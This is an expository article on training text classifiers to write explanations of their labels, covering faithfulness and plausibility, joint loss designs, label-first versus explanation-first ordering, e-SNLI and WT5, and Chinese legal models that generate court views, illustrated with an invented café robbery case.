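# Training classifiers to write explanations of their outputs

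## What does it mean for a classifier to explain itself in text?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one or more labels from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "not spam", 200 bird species, or the offences in a criminal code. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and output labels without reasons. Researchers have therefore tried training them on reasons as well as labels. Many of the resulting models also output a reason, either by copying words from the input or by writing new sentences. Law suits this kind of training well because court documents supply both the right answers and the written reasons for them. In legal judgment prediction, for example, a model predicts the law articles, charge and sentence of a case from a description of its facts.

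Take an invented case under Chinese criminal law. A man picks up a laptop from a café table while its owner is at the counter. The owner catches him at the door. The man punches the owner twice, breaks free and runs, and the police arrest him the next day. The taking was an ordinary theft, but the right charge is robbery. Under Article 269, in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a thief who uses violence at the scene to keep the goods or resist arrest faces punishment under Article 263, the robbery article. In the basic case that means three to ten years in prison and a fine, according to China Daily's 2015 text of the same law. A classifier that reads these facts could output any of the following:

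- "Robbery."
- "Robbery", with the words "punches the owner twice" and "breaks free" highlighted in the description.
- "Robbery", with a written reason: "The defendant secretly took another person's property and used violence at the scene to resist capture. Under Article 269, his conduct constitutes robbery."

Highlighted words are called an extractive rationale, and a newly written reason is called a free-text rationale. The invented reason reads like a court view, the part of a Chinese judgment that gives the court's reasons for the charge and sentence. Legal models already write in this style. The sample opinions in *LegalChainReasoner* (2025) open with "This court holds that" and then give the defendant's purpose, acts and crime.

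*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and describes what researchers want from an extractive rationale. It should be compact, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the highlighted words could replace the whole text. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the evidence. The café highlights don't meet that standard because they leave out the laptop, and without it two punches are only an assault. A free-text rationale can also bring in facts from outside the input. In one of the review's examples, a dog runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in another, and the label is "contradiction". The written explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which neither sentence mentions. In the café case, the outside fact is Article 269.

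When a model learns to write reasons alongside its labels, writing the reasons is an auxiliary task, which is a second task learned during training to help with the main one or to add to it. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for tasks added only to make the model generalise better on the primary task, so in that sense the reasons can serve their purpose even if nobody reads them.

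Macro-F1 is one way to measure whether the labels improve. A label's precision is the share of the classifier's uses of it that are right, and its recall is the share of cases truly carrying the label that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels. Suppose a test set holds 90 thefts and 10 robberies, and a classifier answers "theft" every time. It is right in 90% of cases, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47, because its F1 is about 0.95 for theft and 0 for robbery. The average gives rare and common labels the same weight, but Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that they don't count strictly equally, since a label's precision still depends on how common the other labels are in the test set. Opitz also warns that some papers use the name macro-F1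 for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small gap between scores from different papers may come from the choice of formula alone.

### Three aims

People who ask a classifier for reasons may want a more accurate label, an output a reader can check, or an account of how the model reached its decision. A system can achieve one of these goals while failing at another.

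A model trained on cases in which lawyers had highlighted the decisive words might label the café case "robbery", where an ordinary classifier would have answered "theft". If the model outputs only this label, its answer is better, but the reader still has no explanation to check.

With a written reason, a defence lawyer can look up Article 269 and compare the claim of violence with the police report. Both hold up here, but the model may have chosen "robbery" because descriptions in its training data that mention an arrest "the next day" mostly came from robbery cases. If so, removing the punches from the description would leave the label unchanged, while removing the arrest would change it to "theft". The written reason would then be legally correct but would misstate why the model chose the label.

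Conversely, a wrong label can come with an accurate explanation. Suppose a model wrongly outputs "theft" and explains that the man took the laptop while the owner was away, and it did in fact give no weight to anything after the taking. The explanation is still useful because it shows the lawyer which fact the model ignored. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the general point that when language models explain their own answers, an incorrect prediction can come with an explanation that reflects the reasoning behind it, and a convincing explanation can misstate what drove the prediction.

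A written reason can also be checkable without being correct. If it mentioned a knife, the reader could search the file and find none, whereas a label alone gives the reader no such detail to check.

### Faithful and plausible

Two standard terms for part of this question, "plausible" and "faithful", come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For example, a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions is trained towards what people would write, which favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the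 model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

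Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions, which they did not endorse: two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way; a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar; and the parts of an input contribute independently, some more than others. Researchers used these assumptions to refute explanation methods by counterexample, but any method will fail such a test somewhere because an explanation simplifies what it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure faithfulness by degree.

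Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the assumptions fit large language models badly. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after the tester has deleted every word that expressed it. This last objection seems weaker than the others because, as they acknowledge, when a prediction stays the same without the words used to explain it, that is a sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

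*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure how faithful an explanation is. A second language model, the observer, sees one case and the answer that the model under test gave. It then predicts that model's answer to a slightly different case, both with and without the explanation. The score is the net share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease and income, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, however, they misled all five observer models at once. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were reversed.

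These results suggest that such explanations carry some information, but that any single one may be unreliable. The results come from general-purpose models answering prompts, however, and a classifier trained to imitate the reasons courts give could do better or worse.

### Learned in training, or added afterwards

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides explanation methods into joint methods, which train the explaining component together with the classifier, and post-hoc methods, which probe the classifier after it has been trained. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, repeatedly alters the input, records the classifier's predictions and fits a simple model to them. In the café case, it would drop words from the description, record how the probability of "robbery" changes, and give each word a weight.

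Such a method needs no human-written reasons, and since it leaves the classifier as it was, it cannot make the labels better or worse. It cannot cite Article 269 either. Training on explanations can do both, which is why the rest of the subject turns on what that training changes. (Usage wavers here: Jacovi and Goldberg apply "post-hoc" to a text generator even when it has learned from human explanations.)

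Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other, so an explanation built into the model cannot be assumed to be closer to the truth than one added later. The claim is stronger than usual for models that first extract a few words and then classify from those words alone.

### From annotator rationales to ERASER

The first work in this line aimed to improve accuracy, and its classifier output no explanations. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. They then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. Their classifier, a support vector machine, scores a review by giving each word a weight, and they required it to be more confident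 about the original than about any of the copies. For a positive review, with word weights w, original x and copy v, the condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is the required gap in confidence.

Accuracy on 200 unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, accuracy was already 91.7%. In a separate timing study, three of the four annotators took about twice as long when they marked phrases as well as labels. One person made all the highlights used in training, so the gain depends on a single reader's habits, and readers differ. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as support for a negative one.

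*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) brought written reasons to image classifiers by training a model to complete sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". The paper distinguishes introspection, which explains how a model arrives at its output (a certain filter was highly active), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output (the bird has red eyes), and aims only for justification. The model wrote each sentence from both the image and the predicted species. During training, its reward was the probability that a second classifier, given only the sentence, assigned to the correct species. This pushed the model to mention features that distinguish one species from another. The second classifier identified the species from 59% of the model's sentences, compared with 22% of those from a plain captioning model.

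The model learned from sentences that people had written to describe birds, not to justify a label. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow with the wrong label, "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head, which fit the label but were not in the picture. A reader with the photograph could catch the error, but one without it might accept the explanation because it is fluent and specific.

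*Attentive Explanations* (2016) tried to provide introspection as well, by pairing a written justification with a map of where in the image the system attends. Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to a network's internal summary, so they seemed like a natural way to see how the network reached its decision.

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) used the same film reviews to compare a network that learned its sentence weights from human highlights with one that learned attention weights without them. The first was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%. Crowd workers, who judged only reviews that both networks had classified correctly, preferred the first network's top three sentences for 43% of the reviews and the second's for 20%, and saw no difference in the rest. When both networks were wrong, the first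 tended to pick sentences that supported its mistake, while the second picked more that pointed to the right answer. Strout and colleagues thought these cases too few to be conclusive, but one would expect this pattern from training that rewards convincing evidence.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provided common data for judging plausibility and faithfulness separately. It assembled seven datasets in which people had marked extractive rationales, including film reviews, medical trial reports and factual claims. Agreement with the human markings measures plausibility. For faithfulness, *ERASER* tests the model for the two properties of a good highlight. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only those words. A faithful highlight has a high comprehensiveness score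 and a low sufficiency score. If the probability of "robbery" in the café case is 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the highlights and 0.80 on the highlights alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10.

Attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME better identified what the model had used, scoring higher on both faithfulness measures on all seven.

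Both measures erase parts of the input. DeYoung and colleagues left out the free-text explanations that two of the datasets also contained. Deleting "Under Article 269" from a written reason doesn't change the facts that the classifier read, so free-text rationales need a different kind of test.

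## How is a model trained to produce both a label and an explanation?

A training example for this kind of model has three parts: an input x, the correct label y and an explanation e. In the café case, x is the description of the facts, y is "robbery" and e is the sentence that cites Article 269. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that both y and e become more probable given x.

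The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For the label it is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right label. A model that gives "robbery" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. The explanation is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts them one at a time from the input and the tokens so far. Each token has a loss of its own, and L_explanation is their sum or their average. The joint loss is

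L = L_label + λ L_explanation

The researcher chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives an ordinary classifier, and raising it gives the explanation more weight in the loss. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, L_label + λL_explanation. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) use αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation, which is the same loss with λ = (1 − α)/α, apart from the overall scale.

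The formula has no term that compares the label with the explanation. A large network could therefore keep both terms low by learning to predict charges and to imitate court prose as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) raise this possibility and devise tests for it in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. The model's design determines how one output can depend on the other.

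### Four designs

By the definition of conditional probability, p(e|x,y) = p(y,e|x) / p(y|x). Multiplying both sides by p(y|x), and then repeating the step with y and e exchanged, gives two ways to split the joint probability of a label and an explanation:

p(y,e|x) = p(y|x) p(e|x,y)

p(y,e|x) = p(e|x) p(y|x,e)

Suppose a model gives "robbery" a probability of 0.8 and, after choosing that label, gives the Article 269 sentence a probability of 0.05. The joint probability is 0.04. If the sentence comes first, it might have a probability of 0.041, and "robbery" might then have a probability of 0.976. The product is again 0.04. Taking −log of either product gives the sum of a label loss and an explanation loss, which is the joint loss with λ = 1 and the token losses summed.

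Mathematically, it makes no difference whether the label or the explanation comes first. But a real network has to write one before the other, and mistakes in the first can affect the second.

**Shared encoder, separate outputs.** An encoder is the part of a network that turns the input into a list of numbers summarising it. Here it processes the facts once, and two components use the resulting summary. A classifier picks a label, and a decoder, the part that writes text, produces a reason. In the simplest version, neither output depends on the other, so the model learns p(y|x) and p(e|x). It could answer "theft" but write a fluent reason for robbery. Feeding the chosen label to the decoder fixes this and gives p(y|x)p(e|x,y).

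A single text model writes the label y, such as "robbery", and then the explanation e. Because each token depends on the input x and the tokens before it, the probability of the whole sequence is p(y|x)p(e|x,y), and the model needs no separate parts for the label and the explanation.

In an **explanation-first sequence**, the same model writes the explanation e and then the label y, with joint probability p(e|x)p(y|x,e). It can therefore use both the input x and its own explanation when it predicts the label.

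In a **pipeline**, one model writes the reason from the facts, and another model, trained separately, reads only the reason and outputs the label. The joint probability of the reason and label is then p(e|x)p(y|e), which equals the explanation-first formula only if the reason contains everything in the facts that bears on the label.

A classifier that sees only the explanation often can't determine the label. Camburu and colleagues worked on natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They point out that "A woman is a person" is a sound explanation for two opposite labels. It explains why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

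Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a classifier sees an explanation without the original input, using explanations written by people. On inference, accuracy was 97.7% from the explanation alone and 98.7% with the input added. On multiple-choice common-sense questions from the CoS-E dataset, adding the input raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one version and from 68.6% to 80.8% in a later one. The inference explanations did better partly because the annotators had instructions to make them self-contained.

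Court reasoning looks closer to the inference case, since a court view usually restates the decisive facts. It also tends to name the crime. The café explanation ends with "his conduct constitutes robbery", so the model that wrote it would already have chosen the charge, and the classifier at the end of a pipeline would only have to copy the word "robbery". Likewise, a model that writes the explanation before the label can settle on the label partway through the explanation.

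Hase and colleagues tested a variant that avoids this. Their model writes an explanation arguing for each possible label, and a classifier then scores the labels using the input and the matching explanations. This is practical with three labels, but much less so when the labels cover a whole criminal code, because the model has to write an explanation for every one.

### Where the explanation can act

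In a label-first model, the explanation has no influence on the label of the case it explains. To find the total probability of a label, add up its joint probability with every explanation the model might write:

Σ_e p(y|x) p(e|x,y) = p(y|x) Σ_e p(e|x,y) = p(y|x)

When the model writes the label first, the probabilities of all possible explanations sum to 1, so they don't affect the label's probability. The probability of "robbery" is the same whatever the model then writes about Article 269. The explanation-first sum, Σ_e p(e|x) p(y|x,e), does not simplify in this way. In practice, an explanation-first model rarely computes this sum. It usually writes one explanation and bases the label on it, so a different explanation could lead to a different label.

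The argument has a small exception because it assumes greedy decoding, in which the program fixes each token as it goes. Some programs instead keep several candidate sequences and choose the one with the highest total probability at the end. If the candidates have different labels, a more probable explanation can change which label is chosen.

If the model predicts the label without using a written explanation, the explanations affect the label only through training, by changing the weights. For example, to predict the words "used violence at the scene to resist capture", the network must detect the punches described in the facts of the case. The explanation loss adjusts the weights used to detect them, and the label output uses many of the same weights. In a later case, the model may therefore detect violence after property is taken even if it writes no explanation.

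Camburu and colleagues looked for such an effect by reusing their trained encoder on ten other language tasks. The encoder trained with explanations did significantly better than one trained on labels alone on four tasks and worse on one. They also trained a control whose decoder reproduced the input sentences instead of explaining the label, which did worse on six tasks and better on two. So the benefit came from the content of the explanations and not merely from having text to write, though most of the differences were below one percentage point.

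Since the label comes before the explanation, the program can also stop after generating it, and the label will be the same as if the model had gone on to explain it.

### Training on the right explanation, then reading its own

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a training text from the true earlier tokens, even if its own predictions would have been different. This makes training fast and stable, but at inference (when the trained model handles new cases) there is no true text to read. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this difference in its own model, whose decoder sees the true earlier outputs in training and its own predictions at inference.

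This matters a good deal for an explanation-first classifier. It learns to choose "robbery" after the court's reasoning, which is nearly always sound, but on a new case it must choose after its own reasoning. If it writes that the man took the laptop quietly and walked out, "theft" is the natural next word, and the classifier may choose it even though the facts include two punches. This is error propagation, in which a mistake in an early output causes a mistake in a later one.

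Take some invented figures. A sound explanation leads to the right label 97% of the time, a bad one 30% of the time, and a classifier that goes straight from facts to label is right in 88% of cases. If s is the share of explanations that are sound, the explanation-first model's accuracy is

0.97s + 0.30(1 − s)

If 80% of explanations are sound, accuracy is 83.6%, which is worse than the 88% achieved without explanations. If 95% are sound, accuracy is 93.7%. The break-even share of sound explanations is s = (0.88 − 0.30)/(0.97 − 0.30), or about 87%.

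The classifier's accuracy after a bad explanation (30%) matters as much as its accuracy after a good one (97%). If it were right 60% of the time after a bad explanation, the break-even point would drop to about 76%. Letting the classifier see the facts as well as the explanation gives it a chance to recover from a bad explanation, which it doesn't have in a pipeline, where it sees only the explanation.

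Longer explanations are harder to get right. Suppose that each token independently has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious error. A charge of 7 tokens would then have no serious errors 97% of the time, but a court view of 148 tokens would have none only 48% of the time. Raising that 48% to 87% would require an error rate below 0.1% per token. This calculation overstates the danger, because real errors aren't independent and many are harmless, but a longer text is still more likely to contain a serious error. For this reason, Huang and colleagues found it best to place the court view after all the labels.

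Errors also propagate in a label-first model, but from the label to the explanation. If the model wrongly outputs the charge "theft", it then gives the reader a well-argued explanation for theft. This doesn't make the label any less accurate.

### Seven tokens against 148

The lengths in that example come from the Chinese criminal judgments that Huang and colleagues collected, where the average charge is 7.26 words long and the average court view is 148.28. If each word is one token, a training sequence with a 7-token charge and a 148-token court view has 155 tokens. A standard loss averages over all of them, so only 7 of its 155 terms, or 4.5%, concern the charge. Even fewer help distinguish one charge from another, because in a phrase such as "the crime of robbery" only the last word differs between charges.

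A text's share of the loss terms only roughly indicates its influence on training, because some tokens produce more signal than others. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) sets out the standard gradient, the signal used to change the weights during training. For each token, this is the predicted probabilities minus the right answer, so a token the model already predicts confidently produces almost no signal. Court views are full of stock phrases that a model soon learns, and these then stop drawing training away from the charge. But names, dates and incidental facts stay hard to predict, so training keeps adjusting the model to predict them, which may not help it predict the label.

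One remedy is to weight the two parts separately. In the example, giving each charge token about 21 times the weight of a court-view token makes the two parts count equally. Averaging the loss within each part and setting λ to 1 has the same effect. If the losses are summed instead, λ must be about 0.05, so the same λ can balance the parts quite differently in papers that compute the loss differently.

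In 2018, Camburu and colleagues summed the loss over the words of the explanation and found it much larger than the label loss. They tried values of α, the label's weight, from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.6 worked best. Their explanations are about 12 tokens long, so if each token counts as one loss term, the label still had only about 11% of the total weight, and the two losses evidently don't need to be strictly equal.

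*Balanced Thinking* (2026) applies the same remedy to models that write long reasoning before a short answer. In an ordinary average, the loss on the reasoning can outweigh the loss on a wrong answer. The method splits each sequence into reasoning and answer and weights them separately. It also counts the marker that closes the reasoning as part of the answer, which encourages the model to stop reasoning and answer. One argument for uniform weights is that they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average token loss, as *VCORE* (2025) notes. That average is the right target when all of the text matters, but a classifier's users mostly care about a few of the tokens.

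The other remedy is to give each task its own prompt. The same model receives the café facts twice, once with a prefix asking for the label and once with a prefix asking for the explanation. Each request has its own loss, so a long court view no longer reduces the weight of the charge in training. Hsieh and colleagues train this way and ask only for the label at test time. The drawback, shared with the simplest shared encoder, is that the explanation isn't based on the label unless the explanation prompt includes the label the model has already given. Hase and colleagues tried prompts with and without the label.

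Comparing two papers gives tentative evidence that separate prompts for the label and explanation help accuracy. Both papers used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained text model from Google, and the earlier version of the common-sense questions. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put the label and explanation in one sequence, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 64.8%. With separate prompts, Hase and colleagues got 69.3% or 69.0%, against 68.8% for labels alone. The prompts may not account for the whole gap, because Hase and colleagues scored the listed answers and chose the most likely one, while Wiegreffe and colleagues had the model write out its answer.

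### What each design costs to run

Generating text is the slow part of inference, because each new token needs another pass through the network. Suppose a user wants only the charge for 10,000 cases, with the lengths above. A shared encoder with a classifier generates no tokens. A label-first model generates 70,000, because it can stop after the label. An explanation-first model must generate all 1.55 million, because its label comes after the reasons. A pipeline generates 1.48 million tokens of explanation, which its second model must then process.

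If the user wants a reason for every case, most of the difference disappears, because the label-first model then writes 1.55 million tokens as well. Its one remaining practical advantage is that it can label every case at once and write reasons only for those that somebody asks about.

Pipelines also need two models instead of one, which doubled the parameters from 220 million to 440 million in the comparison by Wiegreffe and colleagues. Writing one explanation per label takes the most computation. The judgments used by Huang and colleagues cover 200 charges, so a single case would need about 29,600 tokens of argument, nearly all of it for charges that nobody would bring.

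### The e-SNLI models and WT5

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues created the e-SNLI dataset by paying 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a standard dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation that had to use some of them. A typical explanation, for a sentence about a man leaning over a pickup truck, was that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Some workers fell back on templates such as "Just because [one sentence] doesn't mean [the other]." The researchers detected these and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. They judged just under 10% of a sample of 1,000 final explanations to be wrong.

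The researchers hoped that explanations would be harder to fake than labels. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, because some words tend to appear with a particular label. For example, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions. When asked for explanations, the same kind of model got about 7 of 100 right.

The label-first model used a shared encoder to summarise each sentence. A classifier predicted the label from the two summaries and their differences. A decoder wrote the explanation from the same inputs, with the label as its first word. That word was the true label during training and the classifier's prediction at test time. The alternative was a pipeline in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone.

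Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) dropped the special architecture in *WT5?!*. They started from T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another and writes a label as a word. To get an explanation, they put "explain" before the input and added "explanation:" and the reason after the label in the training target. For a film review, the whole target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They left the loss, training procedure and network unchanged.

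The prefix makes it easy to train on examples with and without explanations together, because only those with explanations carry the word "explain". With only 100 explanations left in the inference data, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, still labelled about as accurately as with the full set, and its explanations were still closer to the human ones than those of the 2018 models. Learning to copy passages from the input took far more examples. On film reviews, the quality of the extracted passages fell almost to zero when only 100 explanations were left.

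The smaller WT5 model reached 90.9% accuracy on natural language inference and the largest reached 92.3%, against a previous best of 91.6%. Crowd workers judged that 90% of the largest model's explanations supported its labels, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. These judgments are evidence only that the explanations are plausible, and Narang and colleagues warn that reasonable-sounding explanations could be made up.

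The table compares the designs. The T5 figures come from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who rebuilt both designs with the same 220-million-parameter model.

| Task and model | Label only | Label-first | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, recurrent network (Camburu and colleagues) | 84.0% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Inference, T5 (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Common sense, earlier version, T5 (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
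| Common sense, later version, T5 (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

On natural language inference, writing the explanation after the label hardly reduces accuracy, while writing it before the label reduces accuracy by about two percentage points. The pipeline's errors come mostly from the explanations it generates. The 2018 classifier was right 96.8% of the time when given human explanations, but only 81.7% of the time when given explanations from the pipeline's other model.

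The common-sense results are much worse. The common-sense data has fewer than 10,000 training examples, while the inference data has about 549,000, and the later version of the common-sense data also contains many nonsensical explanations. Either of these seems a likelier cause than explanation length. Length can't be the whole reason, because the label-first model loses more accuracy on the later version even though its explanations average 7 tokens, about half as many as in the earlier one.

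Camburu and colleagues argued for accepting the pipeline's lower accuracy because they thought its correct labels were more likely to be right for the right reasons. They based this on grading the explanations for 100 test pairs by hand, where the better pipeline scored 64% and the label-first model scored 35%. Other differences between the models could have contributed to that gap. The label-first model was tuned for label accuracy alone and the pipeline for its text, and the better pipeline also had an attention mechanism that the label-first model lacked.

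### What current fine-tuning keeps

Fine-tuning a current language model to classify and explain still basically follows the WT5 method. The label is text in the same sequence as the explanation, and the model learns the sequence token by token. Both *VCORE* and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* start from a loss that weights all response tokens equally, and the latter keeps teacher forcing even when it changes the weights. Training on explanations and then leaving them out also remains an option, which *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) recommends for language-model classifiers.

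The explanations now often come from another language model. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from inputs such as hospital discharge notes, labelled by whether the patient died within 30 days. They ask a language model to predict the outcome and explain it, and they keep the first attempt with the right label. If no attempt succeeds, they drop the case. This removes explanations that argue for the wrong outcome, but the dropped cases are probably the hard ones.

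*CLSGen* is also a modern form of the shared encoder. A small classifier takes the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and outputs a probability. The model then writes an explanation followed by a label in words. Training minimizes the sum of the classifier's loss and the text's loss, weighted equally. Yoon and colleagues kept the text in the loss because a language model they trained on labels alone had almost stopped producing usable text after 11 passes through the data. The classifier's label and the written label can disagree. The explanation leads up to the written label, so a user who acts on the probability may be reading reasons for a different answer.

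It is still unclear whether a model should give the label or the explanation first. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters that read both images and text, training each on the same explanations in both orders. One task was a visual version of e-SNLI, in which the model decides whether an image supports a sentence. Before fine-tuning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, had an F1 of 79% on contradictions when it explained first and 52% when it answered first, but explaining first also led to more answers in the wrong format. After fine-tuning, the format errors had largely gone, and answering first gave a higher F1 on all three labels for both models, by 1 to 5 points.

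That fits the account of error propagation, since the training explanations had all been written to support the right answer and the models never practised on a bad explanation. The question is still open for harder problems. On a set of 70 difficult questions about images, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better when it explained first, at 77.1% against 75.7%, but that is a difference of one answer.

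## What happened when legal models learned to write court views and statutes?

Chinese courts publish criminal judgments on a website called China Judgments Online. Researchers can extract explanations from these judgments to use as training data, instead of paying people to write them as Camburu and colleagues did for e-SNLI.

### From judgment to training example

The sections of a Chinese judgment mostly have no headings, but they open with stock phrases, and Hou and Zeng (2025), in *ShiZhi*, list the main ones. The facts begin with a phrase such as "after identification", the court view often starts with "the court holds that", and the decision generally follows "in accordance with the law". An invented judgment in the café case might therefore read:

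"The court found that the defendant took a laptop from a café table and, when its owner caught him at the door, punched the owner twice and ran. This court holds that the defendant secretly took another person's property and used violence at the scene to resist capture, which constitutes robbery. Under Articles 263 and 269 of the Criminal Law, the court sentences him to three years and six months in prison."

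A program splits this text with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The first sentence becomes the input and the second becomes the court view. Other patterns extract the charge, the article numbers and the prison term, which serve as labels. Hou and Zeng discarded every case where the patterns missed the facts or the court view, which left more than 110,000 pairs.

Researchers usually also remove complicated cases. In *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases* (2018), Ye, Jiang and colleagues kept only cases with one defendant and one charge. Huang and colleagues dropped cases with several defendants, because each defendant gets a separate result. They also removed 102 general articles of the Criminal Law from the labels, since these don't concern any particular charge. That left 225,843 judgments, with 200 charges and 183 articles.

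The "facts" in such a dataset are the court's own findings, taken from the same document as the verdict. A judge who has decided on robbery has good reason to record the defendant's punches and why he threw them. Predicting the charge from this description is probably easier than predicting it from a police file, so the scores below likely overstate the models' ability.

Huang and colleagues also used the structure of the judgment to set up the training task. Google pretrained T5 by cutting short passages out of ordinary text and having the model fill the gaps in order. Huang and colleagues did the same with judgments, but cut out the article of law, the charge and the sentence. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5 that had already been trained to fill gaps, so it only had to learn what belongs in these ones. To train it to write an explanation as well, they cut out one more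 passage.

### Reasons for a charge already chosen

Ye and colleagues were the first to train a model to write court views. The model received the facts and the correct charge, and wrote the part of the court view that leads up to the charge, about 31 tokens on average. In the notation used earlier, it learned p(e|x,y). Because the charge y was an input, the generated text could justify it but not change it.

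They supplied the charge because the facts often leave out something that the court view must contain. A description of a killing may include only the death and how it happened, while the court view must state whether the defendant killed on purpose or through neglect. The model would have to guess this from the facts alone, but given the charge "negligent homicide", it can write that the defendant was negligent.

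Giving the model the charge made its text more accurate, though no more fluent. BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with the court's own text, rose from 43.7 to 45.8. Three annotators judged 72% of the model's court views fit to use, compared with 64% for a similar network without the charge. Overlap scores need some care because court views are formulaic. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, the full model scored 70.9, but a court view picked at random from another case with the same charge scored 53.6.

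The model was worse at facts it had to work out. Court views in theft cases often say that the defendant stole "several times", which matters legally, but the facts may only describe the thefts one after another. The model got this phrase right in 42.4% of the cases that needed it.

Ye and colleagues also gave the model false charges. In one case the defendant had caused a slight injury, and the correct charge was intentional injury. Given the charge of intentional homicide instead, the model wrote that the defendant had intentionally and illegally deprived someone of life and had caused one person slight injury. Ye and colleagues suggest that readers could take such a contradiction as a sign that the predicted charge is unreliable.

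A court view could reveal a wrong charge, but only when the facts contradict that charge. If a classifier confuses negligent with intentional homicide, the court view will state the intention that fits the wrong charge, and a description of the facts that doesn't mention intention won't contradict it. This is also the distinction for which the model most needed the charge label.

Later work based the text on more labels. A court view usually deals with several legal concepts, such as theft, voluntary surrender and recidivism (reoffending within five years of release). *Divide and Conquer* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents LeGen, a system that predicts which of 101 concepts apply, writes candidate reasons for each one, keeps the candidate that best fits the facts, and merges the results into a court view. The quality of the text depends heavily on the predicted concepts. When ChatGPT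 wrote the court views from a prompt with three worked examples, the average ROUGE score was 30.6 without concepts, 46.4 with predicted concepts and 49.0 with the correct ones.

Three legal experts rated LeGen's fine-tuned version 4.55 out of 5 for legal professionality, compared with 4.03 for the best earlier system. However, the scale measured how many of the applicable concepts the text addressed, so a court view that addressed them all could score highly even if it argued badly for each.

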